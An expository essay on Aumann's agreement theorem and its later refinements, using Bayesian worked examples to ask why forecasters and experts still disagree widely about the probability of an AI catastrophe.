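# Agreement theorems and why honest reasoners about AI risk still disagree

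## The disagreement over AI risk and the ideas needed to analyse it

Agreement theorems are mathematical results about when people who reason well can hold different opinions on the same question. Robert Aumann proved the first in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He showed that two people who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different probabilities for a claim if each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Yet well-informed people openly disagree, by wide margins, about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI (roughly, human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) at 99%. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, puts it at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk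 and P(doom)?* (2025).

Studies in which researchers paid attention to the quality of the argument provide stronger evidence of persistent disagreement than two outspoken individuals do. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people argue about AI risk for eight weeks. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments, and the concerned participants were specialists. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), describes a forecasting tournament with four months of discussion and incentives to share one's best arguments, in which neither side materially moved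 the other either. Karger and colleagues remark that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, that is, people who revise their probabilities exactly as probability theory prescribes.

Specialists and superforecasters agree on some questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups make similar forecasts on most questions about the pace of progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, collected in May and June 2026, of a lesser disaster: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%.

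If two people knowingly disagree, at least one assumption of Aumann's agreement theorem is false of them, and the task is to find out which. The economist Stephen Morris argued that, since apparently rational people disagree in public all the time, they must have started from different prior beliefs. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, replies that Aumann's proof needs several further assumptions which its usual one-sentence statement leaves out, so the disagreement may arise because one of those is false instead. He points out that if scientists who have exchanged views for decades, or jurors at the end of a long trial, count as irrational whenever they still disagree, it is unclear who would count as rational.

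### Degrees of belief

Here, a probability measures how confident a person is in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It is not a frequency, because this century happens only once and we can't repeat it to count catastrophes. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would consider 19 to 1 against to be fair betting odds, ignoring the difficulty of collecting winnings after a catastrophe.

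The *prior* is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before taking in any of the information at issue. The *posterior* is the probability he or she assigns after updating the prior on what he or she has learned. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

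The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the new evidence is if the claim is true as if it is false. In an invented example, a company is about to release an AI system, and Ana, an engineer there, thinks there is a 20% chance that it has a certain hidden flaw, or odds of 1 to 4. She runs a test that flags 80% of flawed systems and 20% of sound ones, and it flags this system. A flag is four times as likely from a flawed system as from a sound one, so her odds become 1/4 × 4 = 1, or even odds, and her posterior is 50%. If the system had passed, the ratio would have been 20/80, her odds 1 to 16, and her posterior about 6%.

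Suppose that a colleague began at 1%, odds of 1 to 99, and sees the same flag. His odds also rise fourfold, to 4 to 99, which is a little under 4%. Both have reasoned perfectly and agree about what the test means, but Ana's odds are still about 25 times his, as they were before the test. When two people agree on the likelihood ratio of shared evidence, it multiplies both their odds by the same factor, so only a long run of evidence, all pointing one way, brings their probabilities close together.

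### States, events and what each person can tell apart

The theorems need a way to describe who knows what. The usual framework, which Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, set out in full, starts from *states of the world*. A state is one complete way things could be, complete at least in every respect that matters to the question. Ana's problem has four, and with her prior of 20% they have these probabilities:

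| State | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| flawed, and the test flags it | 16% |
| flawed, and it passes | 4% |
| sound, and the test flags it | 16% |
| sound, and it passes | 64% |

An *event* is any set of states. "The system is flawed" is the event that consists of the states in the first two rows, and its prior probability is 20%. A person's *information partition* divides the states into groups, where the person cannot tell apart the states within a group. Ana has seen the test result, so her partition has two groups, one containing the two "flag" states and the other containing the two "pass" states. Her colleague Ben shares her prior of 20% but has not seen the result, so his partition is a single group of all four states.

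Knowledge and belief both follow from the partition. A person knows an event if it holds in every state in that person's group. Ana, in the "flag" group, knows that the test flagged the system but not that the system is flawed, because her group also contains a state in which it is sound. Her posterior probability of a flaw is the share of her group's prior probability that falls in states where the system is flawed, which is 16/(16 + 16), again 50%, while Ben's is still 20%.

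Ana and Ben therefore disagree, even though they share a prior and neither has made a mistake. Suppose Ana tells Ben only her probability. He can infer that the test flagged the system, because a pass would have left her near 6%, so he moves to 50% without seeing the test. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) states the intuition behind the whole subject, that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows.

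For AI risk, the states would have to be entire futures, and nobody can list them. Some people doubt that probability is the right tool at all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance, not randomness, dominates in this field, and that other mathematical measures of belief often suit it better. Using them may be good advice for briefing an official, but it does not easily resolve the puzzle, because Pacuit and Yang extend a version of the agreement theorem to a very general class of such measures, under conditions they specify.

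### Common knowledge

Aumann's theorem requires each person's opinion to be *common knowledge*: both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

Comparing private and public messages shows what the extra layers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives an example in which Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then separately sends Barney the same message. Both men know that she is coming. But Barney has to allow for a state in which Fred got no email, and in that state Fred would have to allow for one in which she is not coming. Two steps, from what Barney considers possible to what Fred would consider possible there, therefore lead outside the event that Betty is coming. If Betty instead sends one message to both, each man sees the other's name on it, so neither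 has to allow for a state in which the other got no email.

Formally, a set of states is self-evident if, whenever the true state lies in it, everybody knows that it does. An event is common knowledge when the true state belongs to a self-evident set that lies wholly inside the event. Such a set exists with the joint email but not with the separate emails. With separate emails, any candidate set must include the states that Barney cannot exclude, then the states that Fred could not exclude if one of those were the true state, and so it ends up containing a state in which Betty stays at home.

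The barbecue problem, an old puzzle retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), suggests that the higher layers can affect what people do. Two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and nobody can see his or her own face. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped. Both messy diners already knew that someone was messy, since each could see the other. At the first ring nobody moves. Each of the two then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce anywhere and would have wiped at once, so her own face must be messy too. Both wipe at the second ring. With more messy diners, it takes as many rings as there are messy faces. Without the announcement, the diners could not have worked out that they were messy, however many times the bell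 rang.

Philosophers have doubted whether people ever attain perfect common knowledge. When people share information by email, for example, they may not be certain that everyone has read it. Theorists therefore also use *common p-belief*, in which each layer of belief holds with probability at least p instead of with certainty.

### Honest disagreement, and disagreement about facts

Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement honest when the parties respect each other's relevant abilities and each one's stated opinion is his or her best estimate of the truth, given the information and effort that went into it. The requirements that matter most here are that people state their real probability and that they form it by trying to get the answer right. A campaigner who privately thinks the risk is 5% but says 30% to get people's attention fails the first requirement. Someone who sincerely believes whatever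 suits his career fails the second, and may never notice. Such a person is dishonest in Cowen and Hanson's sense without lying, and they suspect that this kind of self-deception is common. An honest person can still be wrong or poorly informed.

The theorems also apply only to disputes about matters of fact. Under Cowen and Hanson's test, the parties must agree on what the answer would be in each possible world and differ only over which of those worlds is real. Disputes about the age of a car or the correctness of quantum mechanics pass this test, but moral disputes pass only for people who think that moral questions have objectively correct answers. The theorems do not cover policy disagreements that come from different values. For example, two people who both put the risk at 5% can differ over whether to halt AI research because one of them cares more about the diseases that AI might help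 to cure.

Some evidence suggests that the dispute over AI risk is mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. If it were mainly about morals, it would not be puzzling. *Why They Disagree* (2025) finds this pattern in arguments that leading proponents and critics of AI made on the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk, jobs and human relationships. One podcast is a narrow sample, but the finding fits the 2023 exchange, in which the two groups expected different things of AI systems and of society's response to them.

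### The conditions that could fail

Six conditions must hold for the theorems to apply to two people who argue about AI risk. Aumann's original result assumes that the two people's opinions are common knowledge. Real people have to reach common knowledge by talking and thinking, so the conditions also cover communication and computation.

1. They have a common prior, so that only information can separate them. Cowen and Hanson, who hold that theorists can relax many of Aumann's other assumptions without much loss, single this one out as making a big difference.

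2. Their opinions are common knowledge. Publishing a number helps, but people may not take it in. In the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe, those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk, so some of them lacked even the first layer when they made those guesses.

3. It is common knowledge that both are rational and honest. That both *are* so is not enough. If Ben suspects that Ana inflates her numbers to get attention, her 50% no longer tells him what the test found. Lederman's complaint about the usual statement of the theorem concerns premises of this type: people must commonly know which prior they share and that each of them updates on it correctly.

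4. Communication is cheap. An expert's estimate may condense years of reading, and the participants of 2023 had between 25 and 100 hours each.

5. Computation is unlimited. Ben needed one line of arithmetic to get from Ana's number to her evidence. With realistic sets of states the same inference could be far beyond anybody.

6. The question means the same to both. CSET illustrates how easily this goes wrong with a die that has a star on one side and three further sides that might have one. How confident should you be that a star will come up? One sixth is a reasonable answer, since you know of only one star. Could a star come up? Now four sixths is reasonable. In AI risk the wording varies more than that, from extinction to the death of a tenth of humanity within five years, and the assumed background matters as well: in the 2026 survey the median expert gave the latter event a 10% chance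 by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly and 2% if it progresses slowly.

No single kind of evidence can test all six. Theory establishes which conditions suffice for agreement and how far they can be weakened, but not whether any actual person meets them. In a laboratory, the experimenter can give everyone the same prior and control who sees what. This isolates how people use one another's opinions, though usually on small questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Observed exchanges between skeptics and worried experts involve the relevant people and subject, but several conditions may fail at once, and nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. Surveys reach many more people and can check whether they have read the same arguments or understood the same question, but a survey alone does not show what those people would do after hearing each other out. Individual disputes and bets offer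 the most detail about people's reasons but are the hardest to generalize from. *Why They Disagree* cautions that, in all these kinds of evidence, the reasoning a person gives in public may not be what produced the opinion.

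## Aumann's theorem: what it proves and what it assumes

Aumann proved that if two people share a prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge between them, then those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people formed them from quite different information. The theorem does not describe how they reach that agreement. Aumann wrote that he published the result "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework of states, information partitions and self-evident sets.

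### The proof

Ana and Ben care about an event E, such as the system being flawed, and share a prior P, which assigns a probability to each set of states. It is common knowledge that Ana's posterior for E is *a* and that Ben's is *b*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the easiest version of the argument to follow, which assumes finitely many states, each with a positive prior probability.

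1. Take the smallest self-evident set that contains the true state, and call it M. Because the two opinions are common knowledge, Ana's posterior is *a* and Ben's is *b* in every state of M.

2. Split M into Ana's groups, that is, the groups of her information partition. M contains only whole groups. If it contained part of a group, then in that part Ana could not tell whether the true state lay in M, and M would not be self-evident.

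3. In each of these groups, Ana's posterior is the share of the group's prior probability that falls in E, and this share is always *a*. So for every group G inside M, P(E and G) = *a* × P(G). Adding up over all her groups gives P(E and M) = *a* × P(M).

4. Do the same with Ben's groups. They cut M up differently, but they fill the same M and the prior is the same, so P(E and M) = *b* × P(M). Both *a* and *b* therefore equal P(E and M) / P(M).

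By the same arithmetic, if 30% of the people in every school district of a city smoke, then 30% of the city smokes. If the share is also the same in every police district, it must be 30% there too, even if the police districts have different boundaries.

The last step also shows that the two people agree on the prior probability of E given M, which is its probability given only what is common knowledge between them. For example, suppose that Ana and Ben each toss a fair coin, see only their own result, and consider whether the coins match. Whatever Ana sees, her probability of a match is 1/2, and the same is true of Ben. Both facts are common knowledge, and the two agree, as the theorem requires. But if they showed each other the coins, they would know the answer. Lehrer and Samet show in *Agreeing to agree* that common knowledge of equal posteriors requires a finite set of states in which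 it is common knowledge that the people cannot tell whether the event occurred, and in which this stays true once the set itself becomes common knowledge. The two secret coins meet that condition. People can therefore agree in Aumann's sense while leaving a great deal of their evidence unshared. If skeptics and worried experts one day converged on a number for AI risk, that alone would not show that they had pooled what they knew.

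### Why knowing each other's opinion is not enough

The theorem fails if "common knowledge" is replaced with "knowledge", so it isn't enough that people who argue usually know what the other side thinks. Aumann shows this with a small example. There are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Person 1 can't tell α from β, or γ from δ. Person 2 can't tell α, β and γ apart, but recognizes δ. The event consists of α and δ, and the true state is α.

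| State | Does the event occur? | Person 1's posterior | Person 2's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| α (true state) | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| β | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| γ | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| δ | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Person 1's probability is 1/2 and person 2's is 1/3. Each knows the other's probability. Person 2 knows person 1's because it is 1/2 in every state. Person 1 knows the state is α or β, and person 2's probability is 1/3 in both.

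Person 2 does not know that person 1 knows person 2's posterior, because person 2 can't rule out γ. If γ were the true state, person 1 would be unable to rule out δ, and so would not know whether person 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. In terms of the proof, the chain from α to γ to δ means that the smallest self-evident set contains all four states, and person 2's posterior is not constant across it. That posterior is 1/3 in three states, including α, and 1 in the fourth, so it still averages 1/2, the same as person 1's, even though the two posteriors differ in α.

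According to Aumann, two people's opinions can become common knowledge if they trust each other and tell each other their posteriors, though what they hear may change their minds. In his illustration, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

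Now suppose each of them makes four tosses, and one gets three heads while the other gets three tails. Under the same prior, someone who has seen *h* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of heads, so their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3. But neither knows how many tosses the other made. A posterior of 1/3 could come from one toss or from many, and each may be inclined to give more weight to his own tosses. Aumann thought that both should still revise their opinions, but that one exchange might not make them equal, and that they would then need further rounds to reach agreement. Similarly, people who hear an expert announce a 20% risk from AI don't learn how much work went into the estimate.

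### Aumann's own doubt

Aumann noticed that readers could use his result to argue against one of its premises, the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs, which amounts to assuming a common prior. But some people respect each other's opinions and still disagree strongly about probabilities, so if the theorem is right, Harsanyi may have been wrong.

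Aumann did not find this conclusive. He wrote that even people who respect each other's acumen may attribute errors in calculating posteriors to each other. He had in mind systematic biases of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier. Tversky had also suggested to him in conversation that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or conflicts with what they already think.

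This explanation fits the dispute over AI risk, perhaps too easily. A skeptic can think a worried researcher is intelligent and still suspect that years among like-minded colleagues have raised her estimate, while she may suspect that he is avoiding an unpleasant conclusion. Each then treats the other's estimate as weak evidence, even if neither has an unusual prior. We cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether it comes from different priors or from distrust of each other's reasoning.

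### Four assumptions that the usual statement omits

Aumann's doubt was about people who suspect each other of errors. Lederman shows that the theorem is more fragile than that, because it can fail when neither person has made any error at all. He identifies four unstated assumptions:

- The two people commonly know which prior they share.
- They commonly know that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule.
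- They commonly know that whoever knows something also knows that he or she knows it.
- They commonly know that each of them updates only on true propositions.

Lederman stresses the words "commonly know". The usual arguments for the common prior support only the claim that rational people share one. But in Aumann's framework, anything that holds in every state is automatically common knowledge, so a theorist who writes the same prior into every state has assumed much more than that. For each of the four assumptions, Lederman constructs a case in which people satisfy it in the actual state, do not commonly know that they do, and openly disagree.

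Suppose Arnheim and Diotima consider six equally likely states, numbered 1 to 6, and it is common knowledge that they share this prior. The event is that the state is 1 or 6, and the true state is 1. Arnheim can tell only whether the state is in the lower half (1, 2, 3) or the upper half (4, 5, 6). Each half contains one of the two states in the event, so he gives the event a probability of 1/3 either way. Diotima can tell only whether the state is 1 or 2. Since it is, she correctly gives the event a probability of 1/2.

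If the state were 3, 4, 5 or 6, the correct probability for Diotima would be 1/4. But suppose she would overrate state 6 in those states and mistakenly arrive at 1/2 as well. Then she is at 1/2 in every state and Arnheim is at 1/3 in every state, so both probabilities are common knowledge, and they differ. Diotima has not actually made a mistake, but Arnheim can't exclude state 3, in which she would have made one. He therefore can't learn from her 1/2 what he could if he knew that she always calculates correctly.

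Uncertainty about priors has the same effect. In another six-state example, two people called Evens and Odds actually start from the same prior, with all states equally likely. The event is that the state's number is even. Evens can tell only which pair the state belongs to (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6) and always assigns the event probability 1/2. Odds can tell only whether the state is in the lower or the upper half. The true state is in the lower half, where he assigns probability 1/3. In the upper half, the shared prior would give 2/3, but there he would have had a different prior, one that strongly favors state 5, and would again assign 1/3. The two probabilities are therefore common knowledge but unequal.

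Lederman adds a case in which Evens and Odds have common knowledge that they share a prior, but not of which prior it is, and they still disagree. This answers the possible objection that they disagreed before only because they lacked common knowledge that they share a prior. He finds this kind of ignorance quite reasonable. For instance, he is not certain whether the uniquely rational prior, if there is one, would give supersymmetry, a hypothesis in physics, more or less than an even chance. It seems at least as hard to say what probability a reasonable person should give to an AI catastrophe before looking at any evidence.

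The assumption about knowing what one knows allows the proof to divide M into separate groups. Suppose an experimenter shows Clarisse one of six equally likely rectangles from a distance. Four have extreme sizes and two have sizes in between, and she can't distinguish small differences. When she looks at an extreme rectangle, she can't rule out one of the middle ones, so her probability that it is extreme is 1/2. When she looks at a middle one, she can't rule out the other middle one or two of the extreme ones, so her probability is 2/4. Her probability is therefore always 1/2, while that of Walter, who sees nothing, is always 4/6. Clarisse's groups overlap, so adding them up counts the middle rectangles too often. If she knew exactly which rectangles she couldn't rule out, she could count them, and if there were two, she would know that the rectangle was extreme. In Lederman's full version,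 two more outcomes make it possible for the actual Clarisse to know exactly what she knows, and she and Walter still hold 1/2 and 5/8.

Lederman's last case is the simplest and perhaps the most like ordinary life. There are two states, and the second is the true one. A person called Yes is certain of the second state, and would be even if the first were true. A person called Maybe considers both possible. Neither believes anything false, and they have common belief about the probabilities each holds. They disagree because Maybe allows for a state in which Yes is mistaken. He remarks that people routinely consider it possible that others are mistaken.

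The finite examples have "an artificial feel", as he says of two of the groups. Diotima's two figures coincide only if someone chooses her hypothetical mistake precisely. The examples refute Stephen Morris's inference from open disagreement to different priors, but they don't measure how much actual disagreement comes from uncertainty about priors, other people's calculations or the truth of their beliefs.

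### When common knowledge is only approximate

In these examples the opinions themselves are still common knowledge (or, for Yes and Maybe, common belief). Lederman believes that real people have common knowledge less often than theorists tend to claim. If he is right, the theorem would rarely apply to real disputes if it held only for perfect common knowledge.

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that Aumann's theorem still holds approximately when common knowledge is weakened to common p-belief and the common prior is kept. They proved that two posteriors that are common p-belief can differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, gave a different proof and halved the bound to 1 − p. When p is 1, both bounds are zero, which is Aumann's result.

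The proof that Pacuit and Yang present follows the original one, but replaces the self-evident set with a set Z such that, whenever the true state lies in Z, everybody gives Z a probability of at least p. The groups in which Ana gives Z at least that probability form a collection that contains Z. Her posterior is *a* in each group, so *a* is the share of the whole collection that falls in E, just as before. The collection may be larger than Z, but Z makes up at least a fraction p of it. If *x* is the share of Z that falls in E, then *a* can be as low as p*x*, when none of the rest of the collection falls in E, or as high as p*x* + (1 − p), when all of it does. Ben's collection may include different states outside Z, but his posterior has to lie between the same two limits, so the two posteriors differ by at most 1 − p.

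Monderer and Samet's bound, 2(1 − p), allows a gap of 20 percentage points only if p is at most 0.90. Neeman's bound, 1 − p, allows it only if p is at most 0.80. So if two people with a common prior have common p-belief in their opinions at any level above 80%, those opinions are less than 20 points apart.

Neeman also gives an example that reaches his bound, so no tighter bound holds in general. A version for p = 0.80 has three states with prior probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Ana can't tell the first from the second, and Ben can't tell the second from the third. The event consists of the first two states, and the true state is the second. Ana is then certain of the event, while Ben gives it 80%. Each of them also gives the true state a probability of 80%, and it is the only state in which they hold these two opinions. The opinions are therefore common 0.8-belief and differ by exactly 20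 points.

The medians at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exchange, 0.12% and 20%, were also almost exactly 20 points apart. Two people with a common prior could not have common p-belief in those opinions with p much above 80%. After eight weeks of argument, it seems likely that many participants were surer than that of roughly where the other side stood, though some people in the earlier tournament misjudged others' forecasts, so we can't take this for granted. For Yampolskiy and LeCun, at 99% and effectively zero, the same calculation limits p to about 1%. Ignorance of each other's opinions can't plausibly explain a disagreement that large.

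The bounds are much weaker for small probabilities, because they limit the difference in percentage points rather than the ratio. Suppose one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The second thinks a catastrophe is about fifty times as likely, which could easily decide whether a government acts. But the gap is only 4.9 percentage points, and Neeman's bound allows it at any p up to 95.1%. Much of the dispute over AI risk is in this range, where a slight failure of common knowledge leaves room for large differences in the odds.

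Real people also rarely state one exact probability. They say "under 1%" or "somewhere between 10 and 30%", and others may mishear or misremember it. Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, measure approximate common knowledge with two numbers instead of one. Let B be a set of states, which one can think of as the situation the two people are in. The number δ limits how badly either person's information fits B: some collection of that person's groups matches B except for states whose total probability is at most δ times that of B. The number ε limits how often the stated opinions are wrong: in at most a fraction ε of B does either person's posterior lie outside the range that he or she is supposed to hold. Provided that 3δ + 2ε is no more than 1, one can then pick a number from each person's range so that the two numbers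 differ by at most

(2δ + ε) / (1 + δ).

If δ and ε are both 5%, this is about 14 percentage points. If δ and ε are equal, both must be at least about 7% for exact opinions to be 20 points apart. If both are zero, the two ranges must overlap. So under a common prior it cannot be common knowledge that Ana's probability is below 1% and that Ben's is above 10%, even if neither knows the other's exact figure. This matters because the public often knows a prominent person's view on AI risk only to within a broad range.

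Pawlowitsch and colleagues also show how to convert between their measure and a weakened form of common p-belief. With δ and ε at 5%, for example, p is about 90%. Their version's main advantage is that it covers any probability space, including those with a continuum of states, where the probability that someone holds one exact posterior is typically zero.

These results make it hard to attribute a large, lasting disagreement solely to each side being slightly unsure what the other thinks. But they all still assume a common prior and correct updating, so they don't rule out disagreement caused by the failures that Aumann and Lederman describe.

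### Agreement without a common prior

Aumann's proof uses the common prior only at the end, to ensure that both people give E the same probability conditional on M. Ana and Ben could therefore have different priors and still agree, as long as their priors match once conditioned on M. If both are correct Bayesians and their differing posteriors, *a* and *b*, are common knowledge, then *a* is the probability Ana's prior gives E conditional on M alone, and *b* is the probability Ben's prior gives it. They would therefore have disagreed just as much if neither had any private information.

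Yang and Brandenburger (2026), in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*, prove an agreement theorem that needs only a local match of this kind. They do not start from one prior for each person. Each has a collection of conditional probabilities instead, which specify what he or she would believe on learning this or that. The theorem has four conditions:

- Each person's conditional probabilities fit together. Whatever someone learns gets probability 1, and the probabilities for broader and narrower information obey the usual multiplication rule.
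- Each person is certain of his or her own probabilities. The paper's name for this is certainty reflection.
- If someone is certain of something more specific than what he or she has learned, it counts as part of that person's information too. The technical term is 1-closedness.
- The two people hold the same probabilities given the narrowest event that contains the true state and that both of them could learn. This is local consistency, and it takes the place of the common prior.

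Under these conditions, if Alice's and Bob's probabilities for an event are common certainty, the two probabilities are equal. Common certainty has the same layers as common knowledge, but with "gives probability 1 to" in place of "knows".

One example shows how much the priors can differ even when two people end up agreeing. There are four possible states. Before learning anything, Alice is sure that the state is one of the first two, and Bob is sure that it is one of the last two. The true state is the first, and both learn that the state is one of the first two. Their earlier views about the last two states then no longer matter. Each gives the first state a probability of 1/2, and their agreement is common certainty.

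In another example, Alice and Bob are both initially certain that the state is the fourth, and both are wrong. Alice learns that it is the second or third and becomes certain that it is the second. Bob learns only that it is one of the first three and becomes certain that it is the third. It is then common certainty that Alice gives the second state probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0. Their shared prior could not prevent this, because it gave probability 0 to everything they went on to learn. Aumann had excluded such cases by assuming that whatever people might learn, even by pooling their information, has a positive prior probability. Yang and Brandenburger deal with them through 1-closedness, under which each person's certainties count as information. The common certainty of disagreement then disappears, and Alice and Bob can be seen to hold different beliefs given the same event,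 which violates local consistency.

These conditions are easier for real people to meet than a common prior over every possible future, but they are still demanding. A forecaster who wavers between 2% and 8% is not certain of her own probability. Yang and Brandenburger do not know whether their theorem holds without certainty reflection. Their treatment of certainty also requires people to rely on whatever they are sure of as fully as on what they have actually learned, which is risky for anyone who is sometimes certain and wrong.

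Local consistency is the condition most clearly in question in the dispute over AI risk. It allows a skeptic and a worried expert to differ about futures they both already know will not happen, but not about the situation they commonly know they are in, which includes the models companies have released, the experiments both have read about and the arguments both have heard. If their opinions are common certainty and they meet the other conditions, their estimates of 0.12% and 20% reflect different readings of that shared situation.

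## How exchanging opinions brings ideal reasoners to agreement

Aumann's theorem applies only once opinions are common knowledge, which is rarely the case when two people have just begun to argue. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed that ideal Bayesians with a common prior can make their opinions common knowledge by taking turns stating their current probability for the event, even if they never mention their evidence. If both information partitions have finitely many groups, the two people must arrive at the same probability after finitely many statements.

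When Ana states her probability, Ben rules out every state in which she would have stated a different probability. He then recalculates his own probability from the remaining states and announces it, and Ana does the same with his number.

Ideal reasoners learn from each other's opinions instead of bargaining over them. Suppose that Ana and Ben each run the earlier test for a hidden flaw separately, starting from their shared prior of 20%, and both tests flag the system, which puts each of them at 50%. When Ana reports her 50%, Ben infers that her test flagged the system too. A second flag multiplies his odds by four again, from 1 to 4, so he answers 80%. He would have answered 20% if his own test had passed the system, so Ana can tell that his test flagged it, and she moves to 80% as well. The conversation moved both of them by 30 points even though they started it with the same number.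 Splitting the difference would have left them at 50%.

### Why the conversation has to end in agreement

Polemarchakis (2016), in *Rational Dialogs*, gives a compact version of the argument. The public set contains the states that fit everything Ana and Ben have said so far. When Ben states his number, he rules out the states in which he would hold a different one, so he would hold that number in every state that remains. Ana then states hers. If her statement rules out no states, she too would hold her number throughout the public set. Both opinions are therefore common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. If her statement does rule out states, Ben speaks again. A finite set can shrink only finitely many times, so eventually a statement rules out nothing, and by then the two agree.

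Aumann's example with four equally likely states illustrates the process. Ana (person 1) can't tell α from β, or γ from δ, and Ben (person 2) can tell only whether the state is δ. The event whose probability they estimate consists of α and δ, and the true state is α.

| Statement | What it rules out | Public set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: 1/2 | nothing, since she would say 1/2 in every state | α, β, γ, δ |
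| Ben: 1/3 | δ, where he would have said 1 | α, β, γ |
| Ana: 1/2 | γ, where she would now have said 0 | α, β |
| Ben: 1/2 | nothing | α, β |

Ana says 1/2 twice, but Ben learns something only from the second time. Between the two, Ben's answer of 1/3 makes it public that the state is not δ. Ana already knew that, but if the state were γ, she would have learned it only from Ben and would then have dropped to 0. Because she stays at 1/2, Ben can exclude γ. In the barbecue puzzle, the messy diners likewise learn something from the first ring at which nobody wipes that they could not have worked out before it.

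The argument needs finitely many groups. According to Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, L. T. Nielsen extended the result in 1984 to conversations that may go on forever, in which the two opinions converge to the same number with probability 1. Knowing only that a conversation will end after finitely many rounds is not much help to people who argue about AI, because Polemarchakis's argument caps the number of rounds at the number of groups in the first speaker's partition, which is astronomical for somebody who has read about AI for years.

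### Two people who do not move

The 1982 paper also shows that someone watching a conversation may see no sign that the two people are getting closer until they agree. For any whole number n, there is a case in which the conversation takes n steps, and both people repeat the same conflicting numbers for the first n − 1 steps before agreeing at the last.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, construct such a standoff. Ana says 3/4, Ben 1/4, Ana 3/4, Ben 1/4, Ana 3/4, and then Ben says 3/4. Converting their fractions to whole numbers gives 3,280 equally likely states, arranged in five rows and five columns. Ana knows only the true state's row, and Ben knows only its column. The table shows the number of states in which the event occurs ("yes") or doesn't ("no"). The true state is one of the 27 "yes" states at the top left.

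| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 yes, 9 no | – | – | – | – |
| Row 2 | – | 27 yes | 9 no | – | – |
| Row 3 | 72 no | 216 yes | – | – | – |
| Row 4 | – | – | 3 yes | – | 1 no |
| Row 5 | – | 729 no | – | 2,187 yes | – |

In every row three quarters of the states are "yes", so Ben learns nothing from Ana's first statement. He counts 27 "yes" states among the 108 in his column and says 1/4. He would have said the same in columns 2 and 3, but 1 in column 4 and 0 in column 5, so his answer rules out columns 4 and 5. Row 4 now has only "yes" states and row 5 only "no" states, so Ana rules out both rows when she repeats 3/4. That leaves column 2 with only "yes" states and column 3 with only "no" states, so Ben's second 1/4 rules out those columns. The remaining states are all in column 1, in rows 1 and 3, and those in row 3 are all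 "no". When Ana says 3/4 a third time, Ben can therefore infer that she is in row 1, where 27 of the 36 states are "yes", and he changes his answer to 3/4.

Each statement from Ben's first to Ana's last cut the public set to a third of its size or slightly less, from 3,280 states to 1,092, then to 360, 108 and 36, although a listener would have thought both of them stubborn until the end. Weeks in which neither side changes its opinion therefore do not prove that either side is irrational.

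However, this example is a weak excuse for the skeptics and worried experts of 2023. Ana and Ben get stuck because they exchange only numbers. If Ana had said "I am in row 1", Ben would have agreed with her at once. The participants of 2023 spent eight weeks giving each other their reasons, which should have brought them to agreement much faster than exchanging probabilities alone.

### Stating opinions and pooling evidence

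In the standoff, Ana and Ben end with the probability they would have had if they had told each other everything at the start, but this does not always happen. Suppose they each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the two dice show the same face. Each gives a probability of 1/6 regardless of the roll, so, as with the two secret coins, neither learns anything from the other's probability, although naming the faces would settle the question. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call exchanging the information itself direct communication and exchanging probabilities indirect communication. Both lead to agreement, but they can lead to different probabilities.

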